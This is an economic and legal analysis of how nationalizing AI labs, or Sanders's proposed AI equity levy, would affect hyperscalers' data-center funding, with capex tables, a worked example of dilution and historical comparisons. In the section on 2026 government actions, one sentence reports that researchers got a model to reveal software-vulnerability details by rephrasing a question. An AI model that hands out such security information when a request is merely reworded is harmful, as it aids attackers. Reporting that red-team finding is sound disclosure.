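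If the state paid half the rent, the outcome would depend on who kept the machines. The state might use only half of them to slow AI development, and Microsoft could rent out the rest. Or it might keep them all and demand a 50% discount to save money. Microsoft would then do better to end the contract, if it legally could, as long as other customers would replace more than half of the rent. In the table, accepting the discount leaves Microsoft with $13.6 billion, while losing OpenAI leaves it with $14.6 billion once new customers arrive.

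Cancellation looks affordable for both companies on these figures. Alphabet would lose less each quarter than the $5.2 billion European fine it paid. Microsoft would still have $8.6 billion left over, but that surplus would soon disappear. It expects capex of more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, and without OpenAI its operating cash flow would be about $48 billion. Finance leases would delay some of the payments, but Microsoft would be close to needing outside money, which Alphabet already needs.

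### Who would use the machines

Microsoft has planned for the possibility of losing a large customer. In October 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that he wanted "fungible" data centers, which can switch between customers and kinds of work. If all the demand came for a single service, he said, "that's really not a long-term business we want to be in", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. He was turning down some business for this reason and wanted to keep funding Microsoft's own models.

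Part of the spending is easy to redirect. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that about half of Microsoft's capex at that time went to assets meant to last 15 years or more, such as large data center sites. The other half went mainly to processors for Azure, Microsoft's own applications and its research. A building can house another customer's machines as easily as OpenAI's. The processors can also be reused, but they lose value quickly, so a long search for a new customer would be expensive.

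Microsoft has not become less reliant on the labs since Nadella spoke. Its backlog grew by $285 billion, from $392 billion at the end of September 2025 to $677 billion a year later. That is slightly less than the $295 billion of known contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI signed some of its contracts before this period, so the comparison is inexact, but other customers' signed orders can't have grown very much.

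Microsoft would need a year and a half to two years to fill OpenAI's space if revenue from other customers kept growing at the past year's pace. Azure's quarterly revenue grew by about $10.8 billion over that year. OpenAI probably accounted for $4–6 billion of the growth and other customers for the remaining $5–7 billion, while the capacity OpenAI uses now brings in $10 billion a quarter. Other customers might fill it sooner, because Microsoft has been short of machines and could not serve everyone who asked. But Microsoft would also have to fill the machines it has already ordered, which would be arriving at the same time.

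Google would probably need much less time. Its cloud revenue grew by about $15.6 billion over the same year. Even if Anthropic and one-time sales of TPU systems supplied half of that growth, growth from other customers would replace $4.2 billion a quarter in about six months. Google DeepMind also runs its models on TPUs, so it wouldn't have to rewrite much software to use machines that Google had set aside for Anthropic.

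When a hyperscaler gives a machine to its in-house lab instead of renting it to a new customer, it earns no rent, but it can avoid buying another machine. Avoiding that purchase saves cash but slows the growth of total computing capacity.

Microsoft could cut its equipment orders substantially. On the earlier assumption that each dollar of equipment earns $1.50 in rent over six years, OpenAI's payments support up to $160 billion of equipment. If half of that equipment replaced new purchases over two years, Microsoft would spend $40 billion a year less, nearly a quarter of its 2026 plan. For Alphabet, the same calculation gives a reduction of $17 billion a year, or about 8% of its plan. Neither company would need to cut its orders if the in-house labs and waiting customers wanted all the freed machines on top of everything already ordered.

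Some of the lab's customers might also move to the hyperscalers. If a quarter of Anthropic's $17.0 billion in quarterly revenue went to Google's Gemini models, Google would gain about as much revenue as it had lost in rent. It could use the machines Anthropic had given back to help serve those customers.

### The fear of being next

All of these estimates assume that the hyperscalers expect to keep what they build. Suppose Harbor thinks there is a 4% chance each year that the state will take its halls without paying for them. A hall would then have to earn roughly 12% instead of 8% to make up for that risk. Only three of Harbor's halls earn that much, even with Finch still paying, so Harbor would leave the fourth unbuilt even though it has the cash to build it.

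The threshold depends heavily on compensation. Harbor needs to earn about 10% if it expects to be paid half the value of its halls, but 8% is still enough if it expects full market value. The price the state paid for Anthropic could therefore affect data centers that the state never intended to take. Confiscation would save the Treasury around $1.5 trillion at the listing price, but would give Amazon and Google a recent example of what might happen to them.

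Fear of a later takeover would affect hyperscalers' investment in buildings more than in chips. If the risk of takeover is 4% a year, an owner has a 78% chance of keeping a server for its six-year life, but only about a 20% chance of keeping a building for forty years. A worried hyperscaler might keep filling its existing sites with new machines but start no new sites, so its capex could stay high for a while.

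Google might also hesitate to give the freed capacity to its in-house lab, DeepMind. If the state took OpenAI and Anthropic because frontier AI was too dangerous or too valuable for private owners, the same reasoning would apply to DeepMind, especially after it had grown by using their former capacity. The Cairo Review treats seizure as a last step, but it also cites a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence.

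A government that had just taken over a lab would depend on the hyperscalers for machines, so it would have good reason to reassure them. It could sign long-term contracts or promise compensation in advance. It is hard to judge whether companies would believe those promises, because no American government has taken over an AI lab.

### Government action and spending plans in 2026

The government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026, which is the nearest thing to a test. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after their dispute over military uses of Claude. On 12 June Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum as saying, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." He expected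 a chilling effect on research and thought OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model.

The hyperscalers' spending plans rose over the same months, as figures collected by Fitzgerald show.

| Capex planned for 2026, $ billion | January | July | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
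| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| All four | Over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft had the largest increase, but its January figure is an estimate. The other three companies raised their combined plans by about 10%. Alphabet's decision is the most informative because of its timing. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reports that Alphabet raised its forecast with its second-quarter results in July, soon after the June restriction and just after its free cash flow had turned negative.

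The hyperscalers do not stop building at the first sign of government hostility to a lab, but the evidence doesn't support much more than that. Anthropic kept its owners, cash and contracts throughout. The June restriction temporarily interrupted sales of two models, which is a much smaller step than replacing the customer that signs the leases.

Most of the 2026 spending was also hard to change by then, so a hyperscaler that became worried in June would have first cut its plans for 2028, which outsiders can't see. Demand was also growing quickly, and Amazon's Andy Jassy now believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The companies might have raised their plans even further without the dispute, but there is no way to know because there is no unaffected group of similar companies to compare them with.

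According to media reports cited by Roytburg, Amazon's researchers found that they could get Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and they reported this to the White House before the restriction. A company that helps bring about a government action has less reason to fear being the next target, so Amazon's calm in June is a poor guide to how it would react if the state took over Anthropic against Amazon's wishes.

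The small fall in October came from Microsoft's $5 billion cut, which had nothing to do with the government. The cut reflected late deliveries from other companies rather than a choice to invest less, according to Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). If delivery dates alone can move the total by $5 billion, a modest reaction to the June restriction would be very hard to detect.

### Alphabet's fall on 29 October

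Investors reacted much more harshly to Alphabet in October than in July. Its main shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, the day after it published its third-quarter results, their worst day since they began trading over 20 years ago, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, puts the loss in market value at nearly $500 billion. The results also contained several other pieces of bad news, so the fall may not mean that investors turned against AI spending.

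Alphabet's advertising revenue was lower than analysts had expected. Slashdot's *Alphabet Heads For a $500 Billion Drop In Market Value* (2026) notes that searches in Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in conversation, earn less than traditional ones. Users who read an AI answer click on fewer ads. In Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026), Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, called this "Google cannibalizing its own product." He thinks Google has no choice, because otherwise a competitor would do it. Alphabet also had negative free cash flow and lower net income, and one-time items made both worse.

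Borrowing had become expensive too. The US government's ten-year borrowing rate was 4.94% that day, down from more than 5.30% earlier in the month, when it reached its highest level since 2002. High rates hurt a company more if it needs outside money to complete its building program.

Shares in four out of five S&P 500 companies rose while Alphabet's fell. FinancialContent's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) shares are sliding today* (2026) shows Microsoft down 1.3%, Amazon down 3.3% and Meta up 2.7%, apparently at prices taken during the day. If investors had suddenly lost faith in AI data centers in general, all four should have fallen heavily. But Amazon fell nearly 7% in after-hours trading once it had published its own results, so concern about cash was not confined to Alphabet.

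Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, told Marketplace that the fall was an overreaction. He pointed out that Google still took in $63 billion from search in the quarter, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable income to rely on if they overspend on data centers. This supports the view that Alphabet could keep building without the labs, at least as long as people keep clicking on search ads.

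The threat to those ads comes partly from the labs, because ChatGPT and Claude compete with Google for people's questions. A takeover that made the labs' products worse could send some users, and the advertising money they bring, back to Google. A state-owned ChatGPT that stayed free and did not need to make a profit could draw more users away. Alphabet's ability to pay for data centers might then depend more on how the state ran ChatGPT than on whether Anthropic paid its cloud bills.

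The fall in the share price took no cash from Alphabet. But it would now have to sell about 14% more shares to raise another $12.4 billion, the amount it raised from new shares in the third quarter.

Alphabet had confirmed its 2026 plan the evening before the fall, so we can't tell from that plan whether the fall changed anything. That evening it also said capex would "increase significantly" in 2027, but gave no figure. If outside money limits what Alphabet builds, the 2027 figure should be lower than it would have chosen before 29 October. Microsoft can still pay for most of its building from its own cash, so it should have less need to limit its spending.

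## Splitting the hyperscalers into AI and non-AI companies

A government could also take the AI part of each hyperscaler and leave the rest private. On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill along these lines, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies such as Alphabet would have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else, and the public would then receive half of the AI business without paying for it. This would give the state a large say over the AI business's spending. The AI business would get the data centers, but it would probably lose most of the advertising income that helps fund them.

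Sanders's bill had no official cosponsors at the time, according to Munis (2026) in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill is still useful here because its definitions and deadlines are specific enough to apply to real companies' accounts.

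### What counts as an AI business

The bill covers any corporation or partnership whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million in a year. Companies under common control count as one, so Alphabet could not get below the limit by spreading its AI work among subsidiaries.

| Activity | What the bill includes |
| --- | --- |
| AI data centers | Sites used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or racks that can draw 20 kilowatts |
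| AI computing infrastructure | Chips, and the computers, storage and networking equipment that contain them, if they will go into an AI data center or train or run models at scale |
| AI services | Developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations |
| Advanced robotics | Researching or making machines that use AI to work partly or wholly without human control |

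The Treasury would adjust the 10²⁵ figure every year as training methods improved. A business also counts if its activities are "related to" one of the four, so the definition could cover many more businesses.

The bill covers a large new data center based on its power supply and cooling, regardless of the software it runs. Inspectors could check these features easily, but the bill would also cover a site that stored hospital records if Amazon had built it to the same design as its AI sites.

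The $200 million limit applies to income, not spending. Meta spends heavily on data centers, but nearly all of its income comes from advertisers. If the Treasury decided that selling advertisements was not an AI business, Meta could argue that its AI business earned too little to qualify. If that argument succeeded, Meta would keep its lab, data centers and advertising income in one company.

### Ninety days to separate

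The separated AI company could not run any other kind of business, or "hold equity in, provide credit to, or otherwise provide financing to" one. The bill also requires that the company "is not held by any entity engaged in any business other than" AI. It could not share officers or directors with a non-AI company or enter a joint venture with one. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these rules. A company that crossed the $200 million threshold later would have 90 days from that point to comply.

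The drafters presumably meant the ownership rule to forbid a parent company, but the bill does not define "held". If the word covers every shareholder, no company engaged in other business could own shares in the AI company. That would exclude Berkshire Hathaway, which owns insurers and a railroad and bought $10 billion of the $84.8 billion in shares that Alphabet sold in June (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). It might also exclude pension funds and index funds, and with them most of the investors who might pay for a data center.

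The bill would bar the AI company from lending to the search business, but nothing in it clearly stops the search business from lending to the AI company or paying it in advance for computing. Advertising money could therefore still reach the data centers.

The bill has no rule for dividing debts and contracts. Investors who bought Alphabet's bonds relied on search income for repayment, so they would care which company owed them money after the split. Alphabet would also have to divide its purchase commitments, leases and guarantees, which together exceed $1.1 trillion. Rijo reports that Alphabet's $567.7 billion revenue backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. The AI company could keep that stake only if all its partners in the venture were also AI companies.

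A company might well miss the deadline. The tax would still be due, but the bill imposes it on the "separated entity", which would not exist yet.

### Where each business would go

Here is one fairly narrow way to sort the four companies. Treasury regulations could move many of these items.

| | AI company | Other company | Hard to place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Google Cloud, AI chips, Google DeepMind, shares in Anthropic | YouTube, Android, phones | Search and its advertising |
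| Microsoft | Azure, in-house models, shares in OpenAI | Windows, Xbox | Office, with its AI assistant |
| Amazon | Most of AWS, chip design, robot development, shares in Anthropic | Shops, delivery, advertising | Ordinary web hosting on AWS |
| Meta | In-house lab, AI data centers | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | AI that selects posts and advertisements |

Google Search matters most for the funding. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described it as "one seamless search experience across AI Overviews and AI Mode". Someone who types a question into Google often gets an answer written by a Gemini model, so Search could easily count as distributing an AI model.

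The bill threatens data center funding less if the Treasury defines AI more broadly. The public would own half of the AI company under any definition. If the definition were broad enough to include Search, Search and its advertising income would move to the AI company, which would then do nearly everything Google does and could pay for data centers almost as easily as Alphabet does now. Under a narrow definition, the AI company could not pay for its own construction.

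Google DeepMind is hard to carve out for a different reason. It has no shares or customers of its own, and its models run inside Search, Gmail, Google Cloud and the Gemini app, which now has a billion users according to Xinhua. Alphabet could easily move the researchers into a separate AI company, but the search company would still need the models for its products. If it developed a large enough model of its own, it would become an AI company again, so it would have to buy Gemini from the new company. The two businesses have never had to set a price for that.

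Microsoft would have trouble separating its AI and non-AI businesses even in its own accounts, because its largest segment now combines Azure with Office subscriptions. If Azure and Office went to different companies, Azure would lose any subsidy it gets from Office.

Amazon's retail business would lose AWS, which makes 63% of Amazon's operating profit. But AWS would be short of money too, since its capex exceeded its sales in the third quarter. Some of AWS might not be allowed to stay in the AI company, because hosting ordinary websites in older data centers has little to do with AI.

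If the bill covered Meta, Meta's AI company would be in the worst position, because it would own tens of billions of dollars of machines and its only large customer would be the rest of Meta.

### Alphabet's AI company on its own

Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2026 show roughly how much money its AI company would have to raise under the narrow definition. The AI company would get Google Cloud's operating profit of $11.1 billion, but Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, would keep its own operating profit of $39.2 billion.

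Alphabet also had about $9.7 billion of costs and losses that belonged to neither business, up from about $5.9 billion a year earlier, judging by the segment figures in James Sharp's *Alphabet Announces Third Quarter 2025 Results*. These include losses at experimental ventures such as its self-driving cars and the cost of developing Alphabet's general-purpose AI models. Because a good part of the $9.7 billion would go to the AI company with Google DeepMind, the table shows the result with none of it and with all of it.

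| Alphabet's AI company, third quarter of 2026, $ billion | None of the central costs | All of the central costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud's operating profit | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Central costs | 0 | −9.7 |
| Depreciation, which uses no cash | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Cash available before tax | 19.5 | 9.8 |
| Capital expenditure | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| Shortfall | −31.9 | −41.6 |

The table assumes that the AI company owns all the machines and that Search pays just enough rent to cover the cost of those it uses. It counts all of Alphabet's capex as the AI company's, though a little of that is spent on offices. It leaves out taxes, changes in inventory and employees' share-based pay.

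On these figures, the AI company would generate 19 to 38 cents for each dollar of capex, compared with 82 cents for Alphabet as a whole. It would have to raise the shortfall of $128–166 billion a year from outside or build much less.

Google Cloud is growing very fast, but rising capex could offset that growth. Gerut reports that Alphabet's capex is expected to reach $300 billion in 2027, or $75 billion a quarter, but doesn't say who expects it. If Google Cloud's profit tripled again, as it did over the past year, it would reach $33.3 billion a quarter. With everything else unchanged, the shortfall would be $33–43 billion, about the same as now.

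The AI company could sell Google's stake in Anthropic, which was worth about $205 billion at the listing price. But Anthropic would have to double its share count to give the public half, which would cut the stake's value to about $103 billion. That would cover the AI company's shortfall for two and a half to three quarters, if it could sell so many shares without pushing the price down. StorageNewsletter's *Alphabet* (2026) reports a net gain of $98.0 billion in the second quarter, mostly on shares that Alphabet had not sold. Alphabet also owns shares in other companies, but those in non-AI businesses would have to stay with the search company.

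Search could also pay the AI company higher prices for models and computing. To close the gap, the extra payments would have to equal 81–106% of Google Services' operating profit. Search's directors would have no reason to agree to that, and its shareholders could sue them if they did.

A loan is more plausible, because the search company would have plenty of cash and few large projects of its own. But it would come with stricter terms than Alphabet's internal funding. Today Alphabet can move money from Search to DeepMind without requiring repayment. After the split, Alphabet's old shareholders would own all of Search and half of the AI company, so each dollar that Search gave the AI company would cost them 50 cents. They would want Search to charge a full market rate of interest. Headquarters could no longer move money to the best project, which Stein calls "winner-picking", and the two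 companies would have to negotiate the loan's terms.

### New shares under the levy

The public would receive its half in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares that would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury. This would take no cash out of the company, and its data centers, debts and customers would stay the same. The existing owners' stake would fall from all of the company to half.

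The rule for later share sales does more to deter construction. Whenever a covered company issues more shares, including shares it grants to employees, it must give the public an equal number. The public's stake would stay at 50% permanently, even if the public contributed nothing to new buildings.

Suppose Harbor's computing business becomes a separate AI company worth $100 million. It has 100 million shares, worth $1 each, and the public owns half of them. The new company wants to raise $20 million for two new halls. Without the levy, it could sell 20 million shares at $1. With the levy, it must give the public a free share for each one it sells, so investors will pay only 80 cents. The company then has to sell 25 million shares and give the public another 25 million.

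| Harbor's AI company, $ million | Before | After raising 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public fund | 50 | 60 |
| Old private owners | 50 | 40 |
| New investors | 0 | 20 |
| Whole company | 100 | 120 |

The new investors get what they paid for. The old owners lose $10 million, or 50 cents for each dollar Harbor raised, even though the halls are worth what they cost.

To see how good a project has to be, let V be the company's value, K the money it raises by selling shares, and P the value of what it builds. The fund ends up with half of everything, (V + P)/2. The new investors must receive K, which leaves the old owners with

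(V + P)/2 − K

The old owners started with V/2, so they gain from selling shares to build a data center only if its value, P, is more than twice its cost, K. If the company borrows or uses its own cash instead, the old owners share the cost equally with the fund, and the project only has to be worth more than it costs.

A covered company would therefore use its own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares only in an emergency. But Alphabet's AI company would have little cash, and lenders want shareholders' money to absorb losses before their loans do. If the levy had applied to the $84.8 billion of shares Alphabet sold in June, the public would have received free shares of the same value, and existing shareholders would have lost $42.4 billion.

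The levy could also change who works at the AI company. Paying a researcher $1 million in shares would cost the private owners the full $1 million, because the fund would receive matching shares to keep its half of the company. Without the matching shares, the fund would bear half the cost and the private owners would lose only $500,000.

### The $7 trillion fund and its dividend

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates the public's shares at $7 trillion "at current valuations". Those shares would be a 50% stake, so the covered companies would be worth $14 trillion in total. The independent labs account for only about a sixth of the $7 trillion. OpenAI at its March valuation and Anthropic at its listing price are together worth about $2.4 trillion, and half of that is $1.2 trillion. Most of the rest must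 come from hyperscalers and chipmakers, so the estimate relies on a broad definition of AI.

Sanders wants to pay out 5% of the fund each year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. But a company pays the same dividend on every share of a class, so the covered companies would have to pay another $350 billion to their private shareholders.

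That $700 billion is close to the $720–740 billion that the four hyperscalers plan to spend on capex in 2026. Some of the $700 billion would come from chipmakers, which spend far less on data centers. Even so, dividends on this scale would compete directly with construction for money, and the AI companies would already be short of cash.

Avi-Yonah (2026) points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies typically pay no dividends, so a government would have to sell part of its stake to raise revenue. When reporters asked about unprofitable companies, Sanders replied that the public could not lose money on shares it got for free. He is right about the purchase price, but getting shares for free does not produce a dividend or pay for a building.

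### Arguments over the split

The idea came from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they argue that a tax paid in shares would raise revenue, spread wealth and give the public a voice inside the companies. They also see it as compensation for the writing and data that went into the models. They prefer a law to private deals between companies and the president, because a later administration could undo those deals.

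An earlier article, *Sharing the Algorithm* (Bearer-Friend and Polcz, 2025), compares a public stake in the whole firm with a stake in a special entity that holds only its AI. The special entity avoids giving the public a share of unrelated businesses, but the parent company could shift profit out of it. Google could let Search use Gemini for almost nothing and keep the profit in Search. Sanders' ban on common ownership would largely prevent this, because the AI company's private shareholders would want Search to pay a proper price too. But the ban would also cut the AI company off from Google's advertising money.

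The professors' article envisages taking less than a controlling stake, not half, and Bearer-Friend said in GW Today's *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?* that they never specified a rate. They also expect the tax to reduce investment in AI, but accept this because they consider AI's present and growing harms more serious. A supporter who wants AI development to slow could see Alphabet's shortfall as an advantage of the bill.

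Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* objects that the bill would reach Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as the labs. Anyone who wants public control of compute would want that reach, because a bill limited to OpenAI and Anthropic would leave the data centers in private hands. Axios also doubts that a large technology company can distinguish its AI business from the rest, and compares the attempt to separating online from offline business in 1998. Gioino's *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (2026) reports that Sanders acknowledges complications where AI is only part of a company.

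The professors answer that tax law often uses vague terms successfully. Congress never fully defined "income", and the Treasury and the courts have filled in the details. The professors would let the Treasury define AI and revise the definition as companies found ways around it. That works reasonably well for a yearly tax bill but less well for a breakup, because a company that has moved Search to one side of the split can't move it back whenever the regulations change.

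Axios also raises the concern that pension savers' holdings would be diluted. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the cost would fall mainly on the shareholders most able to pay. A saver with $40,000 in the covered companies would lose $20,000 and gain $1,000 a year, a 5% return on the amount lost. Anyone with less than $40,000 invested would be better off, provided the fund could make the payments.

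American Action Forum is more worried about the fund's directors, who would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders could not sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit. The think tank expects politics to replace commercial judgment, and companies to court officials instead of customers. A director could vote against a data center because of its water use. With half the votes, the fund could block a construction plan, but it would need some private support to approve one.

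The fund's directors would pursue the same goals at competing companies. The bill forbids the fund to coordinate rivals and requires it to publish its votes, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when every representative has the same instructions. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute's argument that a government can't regulate neutrally when it owns part of the industry. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point to the bipartisan commission that would run the fund, which they compare to the Federal Reserve. These safeguards wouldn't supply capital, and the bill forbids the fund to rescue a failing AI company, so Congress would have to pass another law to save Alphabet's AI company if it ran out of money.

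Avi-Yonah prefers a golden share because he thinks control matters more than revenue. A golden share would also let Alphabet stay in one piece and keep spending its advertising income on data centers.

### Bell Labs after 1984

Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor, belonged to AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. The local telephone companies paid AT&T a share of their revenue, which supported the lab's basic research. AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, paid for most of the lab's product development. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up the local companies and completed the breakup on 1 January 1984. It had almost two years to prepare, about eight times as long as Sanders would allow.

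Bell Labs stayed with AT&T and lost its funding from local telephone bills. The local companies set up their own smaller research organization, Bellcore. Bell Labs survived because AT&T still had its long-distance and equipment businesses and kept paying for research, but over time more of the work moved toward products that AT&T could sell. In 1996 AT&T separated its equipment business as Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs with it. Lucent did well until the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, then made heavy cuts to the laboratory.

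The crash and growing competition might have hurt Bell Labs even inside the old monopoly, so the breakup can't be blamed for all the damage. Still, the laboratory came to depend on a narrower business and suffered when that business did poorly. Google DeepMind would go through a similar change if only cloud customers funded it.

The comparison with AT&T's breakup is too optimistic about data centers. Research cost AT&T well under a tenth of its revenue after the breakup, so the remaining businesses could fund it for years. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter was 167% of Google Cloud's revenue. An AI company in that position would run short of cash within months unless investors provided more.

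### British Aerospace after 1977

In 1977, Britain's Labour government nationalized aircraft businesses owned by larger companies and left the parent companies private. Vickers and GEC jointly owned the British Aircraft Corporation, and Hawker Siddeley owned separate aircraft and missile subsidiaries. The government combined these with a smaller firm, Scottish Aviation, to form the state-owned British Aerospace.

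This is closer to taking an in-house lab from a hyperscaler, but the aircraft businesses were much easier to remove. They were already companies with their own factories, accounts and order books, and the air force and the airlines kept buying from them. Google DeepMind has nothing comparable, apart from what Search and Google Cloud would agree to pay it.

Investment continued after nationalization. Hawker Siddeley had shelved a small airliner, the HS 146, in 1974 because of rising costs and a weak economy. British Aerospace restarted the project in 1978 with government backing, and the company became a partner in Airbus the next year. A state owner that is willing to spend can evidently fund projects that a private parent has given up. The government began selling British Aerospace to private investors in 1981 and sold its remaining ordinary shares in 1985.

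Sanders' fund would behave differently from that owner. It would take half the shares, contribute no capital, and receive matching shares whenever private investors received shares. British Aerospace's former parents had no duty to finance it either, and they spent their money on their other businesses. If Search ended up in a separate company, its directors could likewise spend the advertising income on something other than data centers.

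## Comparing the ways to reach the hyperscalers' money

The government could control the hyperscalers' cash only by buying the companies, and all four would cost roughly $11 trillion. Cheaper measures would not give it that control. A priority order would let it use existing machines, and a small stake would bring dividends and perhaps some votes. A tax would raise money, but Congress would then have to decide to spend it on data centers. The government could also pay for new capacity itself, by renting or building it.

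### What the Constitution allows

Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They generally ignore any fall in value that the government's plan caused, so officials could not announce a seizure of Alphabet, wait for the shares to collapse and pay the lower price.

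In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court considered who can order a takeover. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled 6–3 against Truman because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote separately that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Later courts have relied heavily on Jackson's opinion.

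Truman could have requisitioned property under the Defense Production Act, but his lawyers considered that too slow for the emergency. That power lapsed in 1953, along with the act's controls on prices, wages and consumer credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who seized Microsoft's data centers without a new law would therefore probably have an even weaker case than Truman had. The law on military conscription still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but Congress wrote it for factories.

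*Youngstown* would not stop Congress from passing a law to take the companies, and Congress would not have to settle the price first. In the 1970s, it transferred the lines of bankrupt northeastern railroads to a new company, Conrail, and paid the owners in Conrail securities. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1974 because the owners could sue the government for any shortfall. The estate of the largest railroad, Penn Central, eventually settled for about $2.1 billion. With companies the size of the hyperscalers, a court could add hundreds of billions of dollars to the price years after the takeover.

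How courts would treat a compulsory transfer of shares without payment, as in Senator Sanders' bill, is harder to predict. In 2015 the Supreme Court found a taking in a program that made raisin growers hand part of their crop to the government, and shares are property too. But the Senate text of the bill presents the transfer as an excise tax under the Internal Revenue Code, and courts very rarely treat a tax as a taking. Opponents could answer that a levy on half a company's shares is a direct tax on property rather than an excise, and the Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population.

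The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 briefing, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, makes only one legal point about this, which is that the companies or their shareholders "may challenge its constitutionality". It doesn't set out their arguments or predict who would win.

### Buying all four companies

The size of Alphabet's fall on 29 October implies the company was worth about $3.4 trillion afterwards. At the end of 2025 Microsoft was worth about $3.6 trillion, Amazon $2.5 trillion and Meta $1.7 trillion. The four figures add up to $11.2 trillion. Share prices have moved since, so the total could easily be off by $2 trillion. Buyers of listed companies also tend to pay more than the market price, and a 25% premium would add $2.8 trillion.

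The purchase would cost as much as the federal government spends in a year and a half, at a little over $7 trillion a year. It would also cost more than ten times the $1,072.7 billion defense budget that the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended for fiscal 2027 in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

The Treasury would have to borrow $11 trillion to buy the shares. It would be no poorer on paper, because the shares would be worth what it had paid, but at the ten-year rate of 4.94% on 29 October, the interest would come to about $550 billion a year. Borrowing that much might also push interest rates up. The four companies generate roughly $700 billion a year in cash before capital spending. Paying the interest out of that would leave about $150 billion, a fifth of what the companies plan to spend on capex in 2026. Construction could continue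 at the present pace only if taxpayers covered the interest or the companies borrowed far more.

Buying only a majority stake would be cheaper. At Microsoft and Amazon each share carries one vote, so just over half the shares would be enough. At Alphabet and Meta the founders hold a majority of the votes through special shares with ten votes each, so the government would need them to sell or a law to override them. The remaining private shareholders could also sue if the state used the company for purposes that cost them money, such as building data centers that nobody else would rent.

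If compute were the main aim, Alphabet would be the obvious company to buy. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts Google's share of the world's AI computing power at about a quarter. But Alphabet alone would cost more than three times the defense budget.

As the sole owner, the government could appoint the directors and have them set the 2027 data center budget. The companies have already ordered much of the equipment, so the government would have less freedom in the first year. From 2028 it could decide how much of the money from search, shopping and software to spend on compute.

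### Whether customers would stay

The government would pay $11.2 trillion largely for future sales, and most of the customers could leave. A little over two-fifths of the four companies' combined revenue comes from outside the United States. The share is roughly half at Alphabet and Microsoft, somewhat more than half at Meta, and about three-tenths at Amazon.

Suppose half of Alphabet's revenue comes from abroad, and foreign customers cut their spending by a fifth once the company is state-owned. Google Services and Google Cloud took in $127 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so Alphabet would lose about $12.7 billion a quarter. If lower costs offset a third of that loss, its operating cash flow would fall by about $8.5 billion, from $42.3 billion to under $34 billion. That would cover about 66 cents of each dollar of capex, down from 82.

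Cloud customers would probably be the slowest to leave. Many have multi-year contracts, and moving a company's systems to another provider is a large project. Advertisers could leave much more easily, since Google sells most search ads through auctions run for each search. They would stay as long as people kept using Google, but people might be less willing to type their medical worries into a government-owned search engine.

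State ownership could also change what Facebook and YouTube may remove. The First Amendment restricts the government but leaves private companies free to delete what they like. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railroad that Congress created, as part of the government under the First Amendment. If courts treated a state-owned Facebook the same way, it would have trouble deleting posts that are offensive but legal, and advertisers have left platforms over such posts.

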